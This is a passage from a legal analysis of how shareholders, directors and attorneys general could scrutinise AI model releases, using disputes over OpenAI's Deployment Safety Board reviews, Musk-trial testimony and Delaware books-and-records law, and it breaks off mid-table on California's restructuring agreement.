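| Release | Who knew at first hand | Did OpenAI skip the safety review? | What it could help to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three enhancements to GPT-4 | Altman, the directors he told, DSB members | Unclear | What the directors knew |
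| GPT-4 test in India | The Microsoft and OpenAI staff who arranged it | Yes, at least at first | A departure from the company's process |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Altman, Murati and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's top lawyer | Apparently not | Why someone might have wanted to avoid review |
| ChatGPT | Altman and the directors he did not tell | No sign that it did | Who made the decision |

#### The GPT-4 enhancements

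In winter 2022 Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarised Hagey's reporting.

This would be good evidence about what the directors knew, because Altman made the statement to the board and a claimant could check it against written records. The meeting minutes should show what he said, and the DSB's files should show what it had approved by then. If both support Toner's account, Altman gave the board false information about a safety review.

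Altman's statement was false but not necessarily a lie, since he might have confused the three enhancements or assumed that approvals he was expecting had already arrived. It is also unclear whether OpenAI released the two unapproved enhancements. If it held them back until the DSB finished its review, the review worked and there is no release to challenge.

The episode would also help the other directors if someone sued them, because they could argue that they relied in good faith on what Altman told them. A claimant would have to bring the case against Altman, who sat on the board and ran the company.

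#### GPT-4 in India

Microsoft made a version of GPT-4 available in India through Bing before the DSB had evaluated it. Campbell told the jury about this, and Hagey had reported it a year earlier. According to Hagey, Altman did not tell the board of directors about the missing approval.

This is the clearest example of a skipped review among the four releases. But Campbell testified that the model did not present a huge risk. She objected because OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". That is a sensible reason to follow a safety process, and it might persuade a board to discipline someone, but it gives a court very little to remedy.

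Zvi saw more serious consequences. Material from the test of a chatbot known as Sydney later entered other models' training data, so he argued that the release plausibly had permanent effects on all future AI systems. This is possible, but a claimant would struggle to prove what those effects were or that they harmed anyone.

It is also unclear who made the decision. Zvi wrote that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to start the test, while *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reported only that he failed to tell the board about it. If Altman approved the test knowing that the DSB had not approved it, he made a deployment decision that bypassed the company's own process. If Microsoft went ahead by itself and Altman found out afterwards, his failure was not telling the board. Emails between the two companies would probably settle this, as would the agreement that set up the DSB if it specified who needed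 whose approval.

#### GPT-4 Turbo and the lawyer's advice

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, has the best witnesses of the four. It also shows that testimony can greatly reduce an accusation.

Hagey reported that Altman told Murati the legal department did not think GPT-4 Turbo needed to go through the DSB. According to Windows Central, this appeared in a screenshot, apparently from Murati's Slack messages, and OpenAI's lead lawyer denied it. Sutskever included the episode in his memo under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", referring to Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021.

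OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever how he knew this. All the screenshots in that part of the memo had come from Murati, and he had never spoken to Kwon about it. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review, although he had thought he knew Altman's position when he wrote the memo. He told Eddy that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

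Sutskever had suggested in the memo that the directors might want to speak to other people, but he did not know whether they had. He had not contacted several of the people he named because, he said, it did not occur to him. He and WilmerHale agree that the board acted without a full inquiry.

Murati could testify about much of what Sutskever could not. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) describes her recorded testimony, which jurors saw on 6 May 2026. A lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had told her the truth about the legal department's view. "No," she replied. She had checked with Kwon, and "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing". But she then made sure the model went through the DSB, to be safe. Peters did not name the model, but the details match GPT-4 Turbo.

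If Murati is right, OpenAI did not skip the review. The claimant then has only a false statement that might have led to a skipped review if Murati had believed it. Murati also knew only what Altman and Kwon had told her. Altman may have misunderstood Kwon, or Kwon may have given an ambiguous answer and clarified it when Murati asked. Any written advice from Kwon to Altman would be the best evidence, but it may be privileged.

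It is also uncertain whether the DSB had to review this model, and Murati's caution suggests that she was not sure. Zvi, who thinks that Altman deserved to be fired, called it "not crazy" to decide against sending GPT-4 Turbo through the DSB, but he objected to lying about the lawyer's opinion. A claimant would need the DSB's rules on which changes to a model required a new review.

Musk's lawyers nevertheless asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume the stronger version of the accusation, that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer, whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, testified that a board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe, according to Piedmont Exedra. Jurors had heard Murati contradict one of the assumed facts the day before. Schizer's opinion about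 the false statement may still be right, but it cannot show that a release without review took place.

#### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner's remark about Twitter is consistent with McCauley's testimony and with Hagey's reporting that Altman had not told the board in advance. Toner and McCauley know first-hand whether anyone told them. "The board" here must mean the outside directors, because Altman was a member.

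The complaint in these accounts is that the directors responsible for the mission had no say in launching ChatGPT, which became OpenAI's most important release. Nothing in the accounts suggests that it missed a safety review. A claimant would have to show that Altman had a duty to consult the directors. The Disney shareholders lost on a similar point, because the chief executive had the power to act without a board vote. A resolution, a bylaw or an established practice of telling the board about major releases would make the claim much stronger.

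The evidence could also support an oversight claim, since a board that learns about a major product from social media may not have a working reporting system. But that claim would be against the directors, including Toner and McCauley. They could reply that they tried to supervise Altman and eventually fired him because they could not. Delaware courts also require a complete failure to set up a reporting system, and a single missed notification falls well short of that.

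### Did safety concerns drive the firing?

According to OpenAI's published summary, WilmerHale found that worries about unsafe or insecure products did not cause the dismissal. Nor did the speed at which OpenAI was developing AI, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners. TechCrunch, by contrast, described the release in India as one of the red flags that led to the firing. Sutskever's memo also had a section about the DSB.

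These accounts seem compatible. The directors seem to have worried mainly about whether they could believe Altman, and safety reviews were one of the subjects on which they thought he had misled them. They could think so without considering any particular model dangerous. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Murati called her own criticism of Altman "completely management related". Zvi also rejected the idea that AI safety was behind the dismissal, and blamed Altman's allies for spreading it.

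WilmerHale's finding about the directors' motives is probably right, and it weakens a claimant's case. If the directors had known of a dangerous release, they would have had strong reasons to raise it, but they did not give one as their reason for dismissing Altman. OpenAI still cannot fairly treat the finding as clearing the four releases, because WilmerHale's published conclusions do not address whether the DSB reviewed each model when it should have.

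There are also reasons for caution about the investigation. The committee that hired WilmerHale consisted of two directors who had joined the board as Altman returned, and it later recommended that the full board endorse his rehiring. That does not mean they influenced the findings. Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt the directors' independence, although he felt too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

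WilmerHale's investigation may matter more for future releases than for past ones. The firm looked into the issues people had raised with the old board and briefed Taylor and Summers several times. If those briefings covered the DSB disputes, Taylor, who still chaired OpenAI's board at the time of the trial, has known since 2024 that colleagues accused Altman of misreporting safety approvals. If the board later received a similar warning and did nothing, a claimant could use the briefings to argue that the directors consciously ignored a known problem, which is much closer to bad faith than missing it the first time.

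### How Altman and OpenAI answered

Altman denied being dishonest, but mostly in general terms. On 12 May 2026 he told the jury that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, he replied, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). When The Verge asked him why the board had lost trust in him, he suggested asking the directors. A claimant in a case about a release would want to ask him narrower questions, such as what Kwon had told him about GPT-4 Turbo and when.

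OpenAI's lawyers focused on the directors' conduct. Sutskever agreed with Eddy that the process was rushed, which he attributed to the board's inexperience. Eddy also brought up an article Toner had published in October 2023, which criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever recalled, praised its competitor Anthropic. Sutskever considered this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and had at one point supported removing Toner from the board. He also testified that the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic on the weekend after the firing, and that Toner seemed the most supportive.

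This could make a jury doubt Toner's judgment or suspect that she favoured a competitor, but it is less damaging to her evidence about specific facts. Whether Altman told the board about ChatGPT does not depend on her opinion of Anthropic, and McCauley supported her on that point.

Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for a long time, which gave him a motive to collect damaging material. But when he testified in 2025 he also had a motive to protect OpenAI, because he still had a financial interest in the company, which had grown in value since he left, and he thought it was probably paying his legal fees. He nevertheless confirmed that the memo reflected his view at the time. Murati is a somewhat stronger witness because she criticised both sides, although she now runs a rival company. She accused Altman of undermining her, but she also criticised the board's decision to fire him and testified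 that it had put OpenAI "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

OpenAI's lawyers also got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. Her answer may have helped OpenAI against Musk, but it would not help much against an attorney general, because being safer than one competitor does not satisfy a duty to benefit all of humanity.

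### Misleading the board and breaching the mission

A claimant would have a good case that Altman was not candid with colleagues. Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley all worked closely with him and gave broadly similar accounts under oath, though the accounts were not independent, since much of the board's information came from Murati. One of the most serious accusations does not seem to depend on her, but it has nothing to do with releasing a model. According to Hagey, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board, and McCauley had said no such thing. Sutskever can testify to what Altman told him, and McCauley to what she said.

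McCauley said candour mattered to the mission because the nonprofit's directors existed to oversee the business and could not do so if they had to doubt what its chief executive told them. She testified that the board "did not have a high degree of confidence at all" that its information allowed it to make informed decisions. Schizer told the court, "What matters is the process issue." He said OpenAI had itself described safety as a key part of its mission, so it had to follow its safety rules.

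This is probably the best argument that the four episodes breached the mission. If the mission depends on directors who can stop the company, then deceiving them undermines the mission even when nothing goes wrong. The argument would justify dismissing a chief executive, and an attorney general might use it to ask for better reporting to the board. But it is a poor basis for challenging a particular release. The claimant would need to show that accurate information could have changed the decision, and in their reported testimony the directors do not say they would have stopped any of the four.

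A claimant would also have difficulty finding a binding text to rely on. There is no sign that the nonprofit's certificate required DSB approval for a release in 2022 or 2023. The restructuring agreements and SB 53, which would now help a claimant most, came later. If an OpenAI executive falsely told the SSC today that a model had passed a review, a claimant could point to much more specific obligations.

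The directors' response makes a claim against them even harder. The memo is excellent evidence that D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley received a warning about the DSB. In the Clovis case, the shareholders alleged that the directors had seen the warnings and carried on. OpenAI's directors fired the chief executive, so they clearly did not ignore what they had read, though one can criticise how they did it.

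A claimant would learn more from the DSB's records than from further testimony about Altman's character. The board's rules, approvals and review dates could show whether Microsoft needed permission in India, whether GPT-4 Turbo went through review in time, and what happened to the two unapproved enhancements. Musk's lawyers had the power to demand such records but had limited reason to pursue them in a case about OpenAI's corporate form.

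## What can shareholders and directors inspect, and what do board minutes show?

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets shareholders request some of a company's internal records before suing over a release. The Clovis shareholders used it to get the slides on which their case depended. Since 2025, however, the law has mostly limited shareholders to material that reached the board. They can learn much of what directors saw and decided, but usually not what safety staff wrote to one another or told executives. OpenAI's shareholders face a further problem, because the committee most likely to have discussed a dangerous model belongs to the nonprofit, which has no shareholders.

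### How a demand works

Any shareholder can make a books-and-records demand, however few shares they own. The 2% minimum applies only to lawsuits that enforce a PBC's balancing duty. Non-voting shares also qualify. Wright (2026) ruled partly in favour of investors who held only non-voting stock in the media company Paramount, in *Metropolitan Water Reclamation District Retirement Fund v. Paramount Global*. An employee who owns stock would qualify, but one who holds only unexercised options probably would not, because the Delaware Code defines a stockholder as someone who owns shares.

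The demand must be in writing and under oath, and it must describe the purpose and the records "with reasonable particularity". If the company refuses, or does not reply within five business days, the shareholder can ask the Court of Chancery to order an inspection. McCarter & English's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Strict Enforcement of Section 220 Procedural Requirements* describes a November 2025 ruling that shareholders can lose an inspection by failing to verify the final version of the demand or by suing before the five days are up. The particularity requirement is easier to meet. Wright (2025) held in *Moran v. Unation, Inc*, one of the first decisions under the amended statute, that a demand is particular enough if the company can understand why the shareholder wants the records and what to look for.

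A shareholder's purpose for inspecting records must relate to their interests as a shareholder. Investigating possible wrongdoing qualifies, but disagreeing with a board's decision does not, according to Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records* (2025). A shareholder who argued only that OpenAI should have spent another month on safety tests would probably get no records. One with grounds to suspect that the Group's directors had weighed investors' returns in a safety decision, which the certificate forbids, would have a much better purpose.

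Small shareholders need to be careful how they state their reasons for wanting records. In a 2020 case about the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen, the Delaware Supreme Court held that shareholders do not have to show that the wrongdoing they suspect would win them a lawsuit. But it left room to refuse an inspection if their only aim is a lawsuit that a procedural obstacle is certain to block. A person with a tiny stake in OpenAI Group cannot bring a balancing-duty claim alone, so they should mention other uses for the records, such as an oversight claim or a proposal for reform. Delaware courts also accept a campaign to replace directors as a use, but such a campaign would be pointless at OpenAI Group, where only the Foundation can appoint directors.

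The shareholder then needs a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing. Delaware judges describe this as the lowest burden of proof in the state's law, and little evidence can satisfy it, as *City of Pontiac Police and Fire Retirement System v. Dayforce, Inc.* shows (Mitchell, 2026). The software company Dayforce told shareholders that none of its executives had discussed future jobs with the buyer, Thoma Bravo, before the company signed a $12.3 billion sale. The day after the announcement, its chief executive posted, "This will continue to be fun!!" There were also signs that Thoma Bravo had wanted to keep the management team, and the company's account of the negotiations differed from its minutes. This evidence met the burden, although it did not prove that anyone had discussed jobs.

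In a case about a model, a similar mismatch might be between a system card that reports a test as completed and an email in which the tester calls the test unfinished. General alarm about AI would not be enough, and evidence that a model caused harm after its release probably wouldn't be either.

### Can shareholders rely on anonymous press reports?

Much of what outsiders know about safety disputes at AI companies comes from news reports that cite anonymous sources. The Delaware Supreme Court considered this kind of evidence in *Paramount v. Rhode Island*, decided 3–2 on 25 March 2026.

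News outlets, often citing anonymous sources, had reported that Paramount's controller, Shari Redstone, might be blocking a sale of the whole company. She reportedly preferred to sell only National Amusements, the company through which she controlled Paramount. Rhode Island's public pension fund demanded Paramount's records in April 2024 and later relied partly on articles published after its demand. A magistrate refused to consider those articles, but Vice Chancellor Laster accepted them and found a credible basis to suspect wrongdoing.

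The justices agreed unanimously that a court can rely on anonymous sources in a news report if it finds the report reliable. But the majority was uneasy about Laster's suggestion that articles in reputable publications will generally be reliable enough, as Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Bright Line Rules in Section 220* (2026) explains. The majority upheld his finding because he had not relied on the outlets' reputations alone. A claimant should therefore be ready to show why a particular article is reliable, for instance because it is detailed and other reporting supports it. Hagey's account of the disputes over the Deployment Safety Board might well have met this test, though a sentence reporting that "some staff were concerned" probably would not.

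The justices disagreed about whether courts may consider evidence that emerges after the demand. The majority held that shareholders must normally rely on what their demand identified and what was available to them at the time, but that in "exceptional circumstances" a court may consider later evidence if it is material and does not prejudice the company. According to Reynolds, who has covered Delaware corporate law for over 40 years, Chief Justice Seitz and Justice Valihura wanted to exclude later evidence altogether, to discourage "a premature race to the courthouse".

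Problems with an AI model may come to light months after its release. If a shareholder sends a demand to inspect company records in the first week, a court will probably judge it on the evidence available at that time, and the shareholder may need to send another when more emerges.

The ruling applied section 220 as it stood before the 2025 amendments. Rosenello and Brown, in *Hindsight Is 20/20*, expect the ruling's approach to later evidence to remain relevant, because the amendments mostly narrowed the range of available documents and left the credible-basis test largely intact.

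### The closed list

Section 220 gives shareholders access to "books and records", a term it used to leave undefined. Courts usually granted access only to formal board papers, and the law firm Morris James (2026) says informal materials such as emails were the exception even then. But judges did sometimes order companies to hand over directors' and officers' emails and text messages, as in a 2019 case about the software company Palantir. Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello complained in *New Day, New Rules* that demands often took months to resolve and came to resemble the exchange of documents in a lawsuit.

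Delaware's legislature replaced this approach in March 2025 with a list of nine kinds of record. The new rules apply to demands made after 17 February 2025.

| Record on the list | Limit in the statute | What it could show about a release |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation and documents it incorporates | None | The exact wording of the mission |
| Bylaws | Current version | Which decisions need a board vote |
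| Minutes of shareholder meetings and written consents | Past three years | Usually little |
| Communications to shareholders generally | Past three years | What the company told investors about safety |
| Minutes of board and committee meetings, and records of their actions | None | Who took part in the decision and what they discussed |
| Materials given to the board or a committee | Only in connection with actions that the board or committee took | Test results and warnings that directors received |
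| Annual financial statements | Past three years | How much the company depended on new models |
| Agreements that give particular shareholders control rights | None | Whether an investor could influence the decision |
| Independence questionnaires for directors and officers | None | Directors' ties to customers or investors |

The questionnaires could help reveal directors' conflicts of interest. Two directors who joined both of OpenAI's boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain. A director whose company wants a new model soon may find it harder to judge impartially whether to delay its release.

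The limit on board materials could make oversight cases harder to prove. Suppose executives sent OpenAI Group's directors an alarming test report for information, and the directors did nothing. A shareholder trying to prove that they ignored a warning would need that report most. But the company could argue that the report is not on the list because the board took no action. The shareholder could reply that letting the launch proceed was itself an action. Neither Wright nor Mitchell had to decide this point.

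Companies can redact anything not specifically related to the shareholder's purpose. They can also restrict how the shareholder uses the documents, and the two sides typically sign a confidentiality agreement, according to Mondaq. The public may therefore learn nothing of what a shareholder finds in an inspection, at least until someone sues.

A company may also prevent selective quotation by requiring that everything it hands over counts as part of any later complaint. If a complaint quoted a director asking whether a model was safe, the judge could also read the safety team's reassuring answer on the next page and might dismiss the case because of it.

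### Asking for more than the list

Courts can order a substitute for the following records if they do not exist: shareholder minutes and consents, board and committee minutes and records of action, annual financial statements and, for listed companies, independence questionnaires. The substitute must be the "functional equivalent" of the missing record, and the court can order only what is "necessary and essential" to the shareholder's purpose. Materials given to the board do not qualify for a substitute.

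In *Moran*, Wright defined a functional equivalent as a document that contains substantially the same information as the missing one and would lead a reasonable reader to substantially the same conclusions. If OpenAI Group's directors approved a release on a call and nobody took minutes, a follow-up email listing who attended and what they decided should qualify, but an engineer's message complaining about the approval would not.

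For any other document, the shareholder must show a "compelling need" and prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the specific record is necessary and essential. This is much harder than showing a credible basis. Wright interpreted a compelling need to mean that the record is pivotal to the shareholder's purpose and that the information is unavailable from the listed records or another source. Clear and convincing evidence must make the point "highly probable, reasonably certain, and free from serious doubt". But Wright did not think shareholders have to identify each document by author, date and subject line, because they could rarely know these details.

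Robert Moran got nearly everything he asked for, including tax returns and the records behind the company's valuations, but his case was unusual. He was the former chief executive of Unation, an events platform, and its largest outside shareholder, and he alleged that its chairman had kept even basic financial information from him. Unation never hired a lawyer to contest the case, so Wright accepted the allegations as true. OpenAI or Anthropic would almost certainly contest a similar case.

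The Dayforce case is a better guide because the company fought it at trial. Dayforce had already produced 54 documents, including formal board materials. The shareholders also wanted informal messages about the chief executive's future job, and emails or notes from executive sessions at three board meetings. No separate minutes existed for those sessions. Mitchell refused both requests because the shareholders had not shown that notes of the sessions existed, or that informal messages were the only meaningful source of the information. But Mitchell granted access to financial forecasts that the board had reviewed at four meetings, because they showed what information the directors had.

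Wright and Mitchell are magistrates, and a more senior judge could disagree with them. But if Mitchell's approach prevails, a board can keep a difficult discussion about safety from shareholders by holding it in an executive session and recording only that the session took place. Doing so carries some risk for the board, because minutes that show no discussion of safety can help a shareholder who claims the directors failed to supervise.

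### When a news report contradicts the minutes

Shareholders have a stronger argument for seeing informal records if the minutes are misleading. Wright's 2026 decision in another dispute over Paramount's sale is an example. The board had set up a special committee to negotiate the sale. Its minutes for 19 March 2024 recorded that certain directors, three of whom sat on the committee, would not stand for re-election. In August 2025 The New York Times published an article based partly on interviews with Redstone. She admitted forcing the directors out and, according to the article, did so to make an agreement easier to reach.

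Wright found that the formal records gave an inaccurate picture of the departures. The article did not establish Redstone's motive, which might have been to make the committee less quarrelsome or to remove opponents of a particular deal. He therefore ruled that the shareholders could see informal board materials about the departures, including emails among directors. He refused them materials that only officers and employees had seen, because nothing suggested that Paramount's officers were involved.

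An AI developer's records could be misleading in the same way. For example, minutes might record that a director left to pursue other interests, while a well-sourced article reported that colleagues pushed the director out for opposing a launch. But Wright applied the old statute, under which shareholders had to prove their need for informal records only on the balance of probabilities. Rosenello and Brown think the result might be different under the new statute.

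### Test reports, safety memos and staff messages

Shareholders will rarely get documents about a release if those documents never reached the board. The list of records they can inspect includes a test report that directors received before voting on a launch, but not the copy in the testing team's files. It also excludes a Safety Advisory Group memo that went only to the chief executive and a warning that an engineer posted on Slack. Sam Altman's seat on OpenAI Group's board probably makes no difference, because a memo he receives as chief executive has not gone to the board.

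The Safety Advisory Group's recommendation may have the best chance of passing the compelling-need test. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the group makes a recommendation before a release, so a claimant could name the document and give good reasons to think it exists. The Dayforce shareholders could not do this for the notes they wanted. If the board played no part in the release, the recommendation might also be the best evidence of what the decision-maker knew.

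OpenAI could reply that the shareholder does not need records beyond the board minutes. If the minutes contain no discussion of a dangerous model, the shareholder may already have enough to allege that the directors failed to supervise, and Delaware courts order a company to produce only what is sufficient for the stated purpose. The shareholder would do better to say they are investigating the executive who approved the release, since board minutes would be of little use for that.

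Staff messages would be even harder to get. The shareholder would have to know roughly which messages mattered, and would probably need help from someone who had read them.

A more realistic request may be for records showing how warnings are supposed to reach the board. In a case about Amazon under the old statute, the court ordered the company to produce records identifying its procedures for reporting antitrust compliance to management and the board, according to Morris James. A similar request to an AI developer would cover its rules for reporting failed tests and staff objections. Those rules are on the new list only if directors received them in connection with something the board did. Otherwise, the shareholder would again have to show a compelling need.

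### Why OpenAI's most useful minutes are out of reach

The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, so its minutes belong to the Foundation. Section 220 sometimes lets shareholders inspect a subsidiary's records, but the Foundation controls the Group, so it isn't a subsidiary. A Group shareholder could therefore see an SSC document only if the Group also had it in a form the statute covers. A request to delay a model would qualify if the Group's directors received and acted on it.

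The public cannot use section 220 to inspect the Foundation's records directly. The section also covers members of corporations without shares, but charities whose directors choose their own successors often have no members. Being an intended beneficiary does not make someone a member, even if the beneficiaries are all of humanity. Anyone can read the Foundation's annual tax return, which lists the directors and their pay but does not include minutes.

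The Foundation owns about a quarter of the Group's shares, so it could make a demand itself. It presumably has easier ways to get documents, including the unpublished contract that gives the SSC its approval right, but it could fall back on a demand if the Group refused to cooperate.

Anthropic's shareholders are in a simpler position because the company has no parent charity. Its own board and committee minutes should include whatever its directors discussed about a release. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is separate from the company, and section 220 gives shareholders no right to the trustees' private deliberations.

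### What directors can see

Directors have a much wider right to inspect than shareholders. Section 220(d) lets them examine books and records "and other corporate records" for any purpose reasonably related to their position. They do not have to show a credible basis or a compelling need. If the company objects, it must prove that their purpose is improper. A director of OpenAI Group who was about to vote on a launch could ask for the raw test logs, the Safety Advisory Group's memos and relevant staff messages.

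OpenAI's independent directors could have used this right in 2023 to ask for the Deployment Safety Board's approvals and check them against what Altman had said. Instead, they relied heavily on Mira Murati's screenshots. A formal request would probably have alerted Altman, which might explain why they preferred not to make one. OpenAI could also have argued that the right covered only the nonprofit's records, because a subsidiary ran the business and the subsection on directors does not mention subsidiaries.

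The same problem could affect Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair. He is on the Foundation's board but not the Group's, so he lacks a director's right to search the Group's files. He has a right to see whatever the Group's directors receive on safety and security, but that does not help him if executives send those directors nothing. The SSC's contract with the Group may give it broader access.

Directors' inspection rights give an outside claimant little direct help. Directors must keep company information confidential, and they lose the right to inspect when they leave the board. But the right makes it harder for directors to excuse themselves by arguing that executives withheld information from them, particularly if they had been told of a troubling report and never asked for it.

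### Waivers and stock market listings

Some private companies ask employees and investors to waive their inspection rights when they receive shares. The vaping company Juul, then based in San Francisco, attached such a waiver to employees' stock options. When a former employee demanded records under California law, the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled in 2020 that Delaware law governed his rights because Juul was a Delaware corporation. The court did not decide whether the waiver was valid under section 220, Delaware's inspection statute.

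Companies have a reasonable case for enforcing waivers of inspection rights. In 2021 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld an agreement in which sophisticated investors gave up another statutory right, to have a court value their shares after a merger. An employee who had to accept standard terms to receive part of their pay could argue that their situation was different. The first step for a claimant with shares in a private AI developer is to check the share agreement for a waiver.

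These waivers typically end when a company first sells shares to the public, and people who buy shares on a stock exchange do not sign them. A listing by OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore greatly increase the number of people who could make a demand. They would include pension funds like those that investigated Paramount and Dayforce. Such funds have experienced lawyers and can easily keep a small holding in every large company.

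However, a listing would barely change which documents shareholders could see. The closed list would be the same, except that a court could order a substitute for missing independence questionnaires. The SSC's minutes would still belong to the Foundation. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the SSC's contractual rights would survive a listing. Shareholders who bought after a release would struggle to sue on the company's behalf over that release, because Delaware generally requires them to have owned shares at the time of the wrongdoing.

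### What silence in the minutes can prove

Minutes rarely record in full what directors thought. Someone usually writes them after the meeting, often with a lawyer's help, and may reduce a long argument to a sentence noting that the board discussed the matter. Minutes are better evidence of who attended, which papers the directors had and what they decided. They can also be good evidence that directors did not discuss a subject.

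The leading example is *Marchand v. Barnhill*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 2019. In 2015, Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, had a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The company recalled all its products, stopped production at its plants and laid off more than a third of its staff. A shareholder inspected the company's records and then sued the directors.

The minutes were the most damaging evidence. Managers had received reports of contamination in the years before the deaths, but the minutes contained no sign that they had told the board or that the board had regularly discussed food safety. The board had no committee responsible for food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The directors replied that Blue Bell had safety manuals, that regulators inspected its plants and that managers briefed the board on operations. The court did not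 think this was enough and allowed the oversight claim to proceed. It reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" because ice cream was the company's only business, so the directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it themselves.

The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Shareholders had obtained more than 630,000 pages through section 220. Vice Chancellor Zurn found it reasonable to infer that the board had no proper system for monitoring aircraft safety. No committee was specifically responsible for safety, and the board did not regularly set aside time for it. Managers reported to the board mainly on production and business matters.

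After the second crash, a leading Boeing director told journalists that the board had met quickly after the first one and considered grounding the plane. The records did not support this. Zurn treated the false account as evidence that the directors knew what they should have done. The case settled for $237.5 million before trial.

Most leading AI developers say publicly that they take safety extremely seriously, and OpenAI has told two attorneys general that its directors will put the mission first in safety decisions. If a developer's board minutes from a year of releases contained nothing about test results, a claimant could use such statements to argue that the directors knew they had to supervise safety but failed to.

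The argument works only if the claimant has all the minutes. Dayforce and Paramount both certified that their production was complete, and a claimant should ask for the same certification, because the directors could otherwise produce missing minutes later. Redactions and unrecorded executive sessions would also weaken the argument.

Even a modest record of discussion, such as a short safety update every quarter, would make a *Marchand* claim much harder. The claimant would probably have to show instead that the board ignored a warning, as in *Clovis*.

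### The SSC's two delays

OpenAI has better evidence of supervision than Blue Bell or Boeing had, because Kolter testified at the Musk trial about the SSC's two formal requests for delays. Not For Private Gain reports that he also said the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

This testimony would make it very difficult to argue that OpenAI had no system for supervising releases, because it is sworn and describes the committee using its most important power. But Kolter was describing his own committee's work, and the testimony's weight depends largely on details that are not public. Two long delays over serious dangers would be strong evidence of the committee's independence, but management might have had no reason to resist two short delays over unfinished paperwork.

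The delays could also help a claimant challenge a different release. If the SSC held back one model because a safeguard was incomplete and later allowed another with the same gap, its members would have to explain the difference. They might have had a good reason, such as stronger protection elsewhere, but the comparison would be hard to dismiss as hindsight because the SSC would have set the standard itself. The claimant would need the SSC's minutes and papers for both decisions.

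The Group's minutes may not reliably show whether anyone was supervising safety. If they contain little about safety, the Group's directors can point out that the SSC was responsible for it. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the Group is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research staff, so he may have been speaking loosely. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the SSC, whose members are all part-time directors, has dedicated staff to help it oversee the Group. A claimant would have to read both boards' minutes to find out whether each was relying on the other.

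## What can attorneys general and federal agencies obtain?

Officials can demand most of the records that shareholders cannot get, including the SSC's minutes, raw test results and messages between staff. They can usually request these records before they have much evidence of wrongdoing. Several were investigating OpenAI in 2026, and California sued it in November. But these inquiries mostly concern consumer protection and public safety rather than the mission, and officials may never publish much of what they find.

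### The power to supervise charities

California's statute for supervising charities begins at section 12580 of its Government Code. The California Attorney General's 2025 agreement with OpenAI summarises the statute as giving the attorney general primary responsibility for making sure that charities comply with their articles of incorporation and for protecting their assets. The statute also covers charities incorporated elsewhere that do business or hold assets in California, including the OpenAI Foundation, a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in San Francisco.

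Section 12588 lets the attorney general investigate whether a charity is carrying out the purposes in its founding documents, which is very close to what a claimant would have to prove. The attorney general can order people, including those outside the charity, to testify under oath and produce documents, so an order could reach OpenAI Group's executives as well as the Foundation's directors. The section lists mostly financial documents, but it also includes memoranda and papers, which should cover minutes. Section 12591 lets the attorney general go to court to enforce the law.

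An attorney general, unlike any shareholder, could use these powers to ask Zico Kolter which two models the SSC delayed, and to compare the committee's documents on those models with its documents on a model it allowed.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, has described her role as representing a nonprofit's beneficiaries. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, she began reviewing OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2024 in response to news of the company's plans, and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyse the transaction. The review took more than a year. OpenAI had a strong reason to cooperate because it wanted her not to object. It does not need her consent to release a model, so she would have less leverage in an inquiry into a release.

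### What the restructuring agreements require OpenAI to disclose

The restructuring agreements give the attorneys general regular information about OpenAI but no clear right to the records of a particular release.

| Paragraph of the California agreement | What OpenAI must provide | Does it cover a particular release? |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | The contract that gives the SSC its approval right, and any material amendments | No, but the contract should show which decisions need approval |
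| 11 | Advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority | No |
| 17 | A public report, at least annually, showing progress towards the mission | Only if OpenAI chooses to discuss one |
| 18 | Meetings with a Foundation committee twice a year and with senior Group staff every quarter | Possibly, if the attorney general raises it |
| 19 and 20 | 21 days' notice of certain corporate changes, with all material facts | No |
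| 22 and 28 | Accurate and complete information during the 2025 review | Only if OpenAI described the release in that review |

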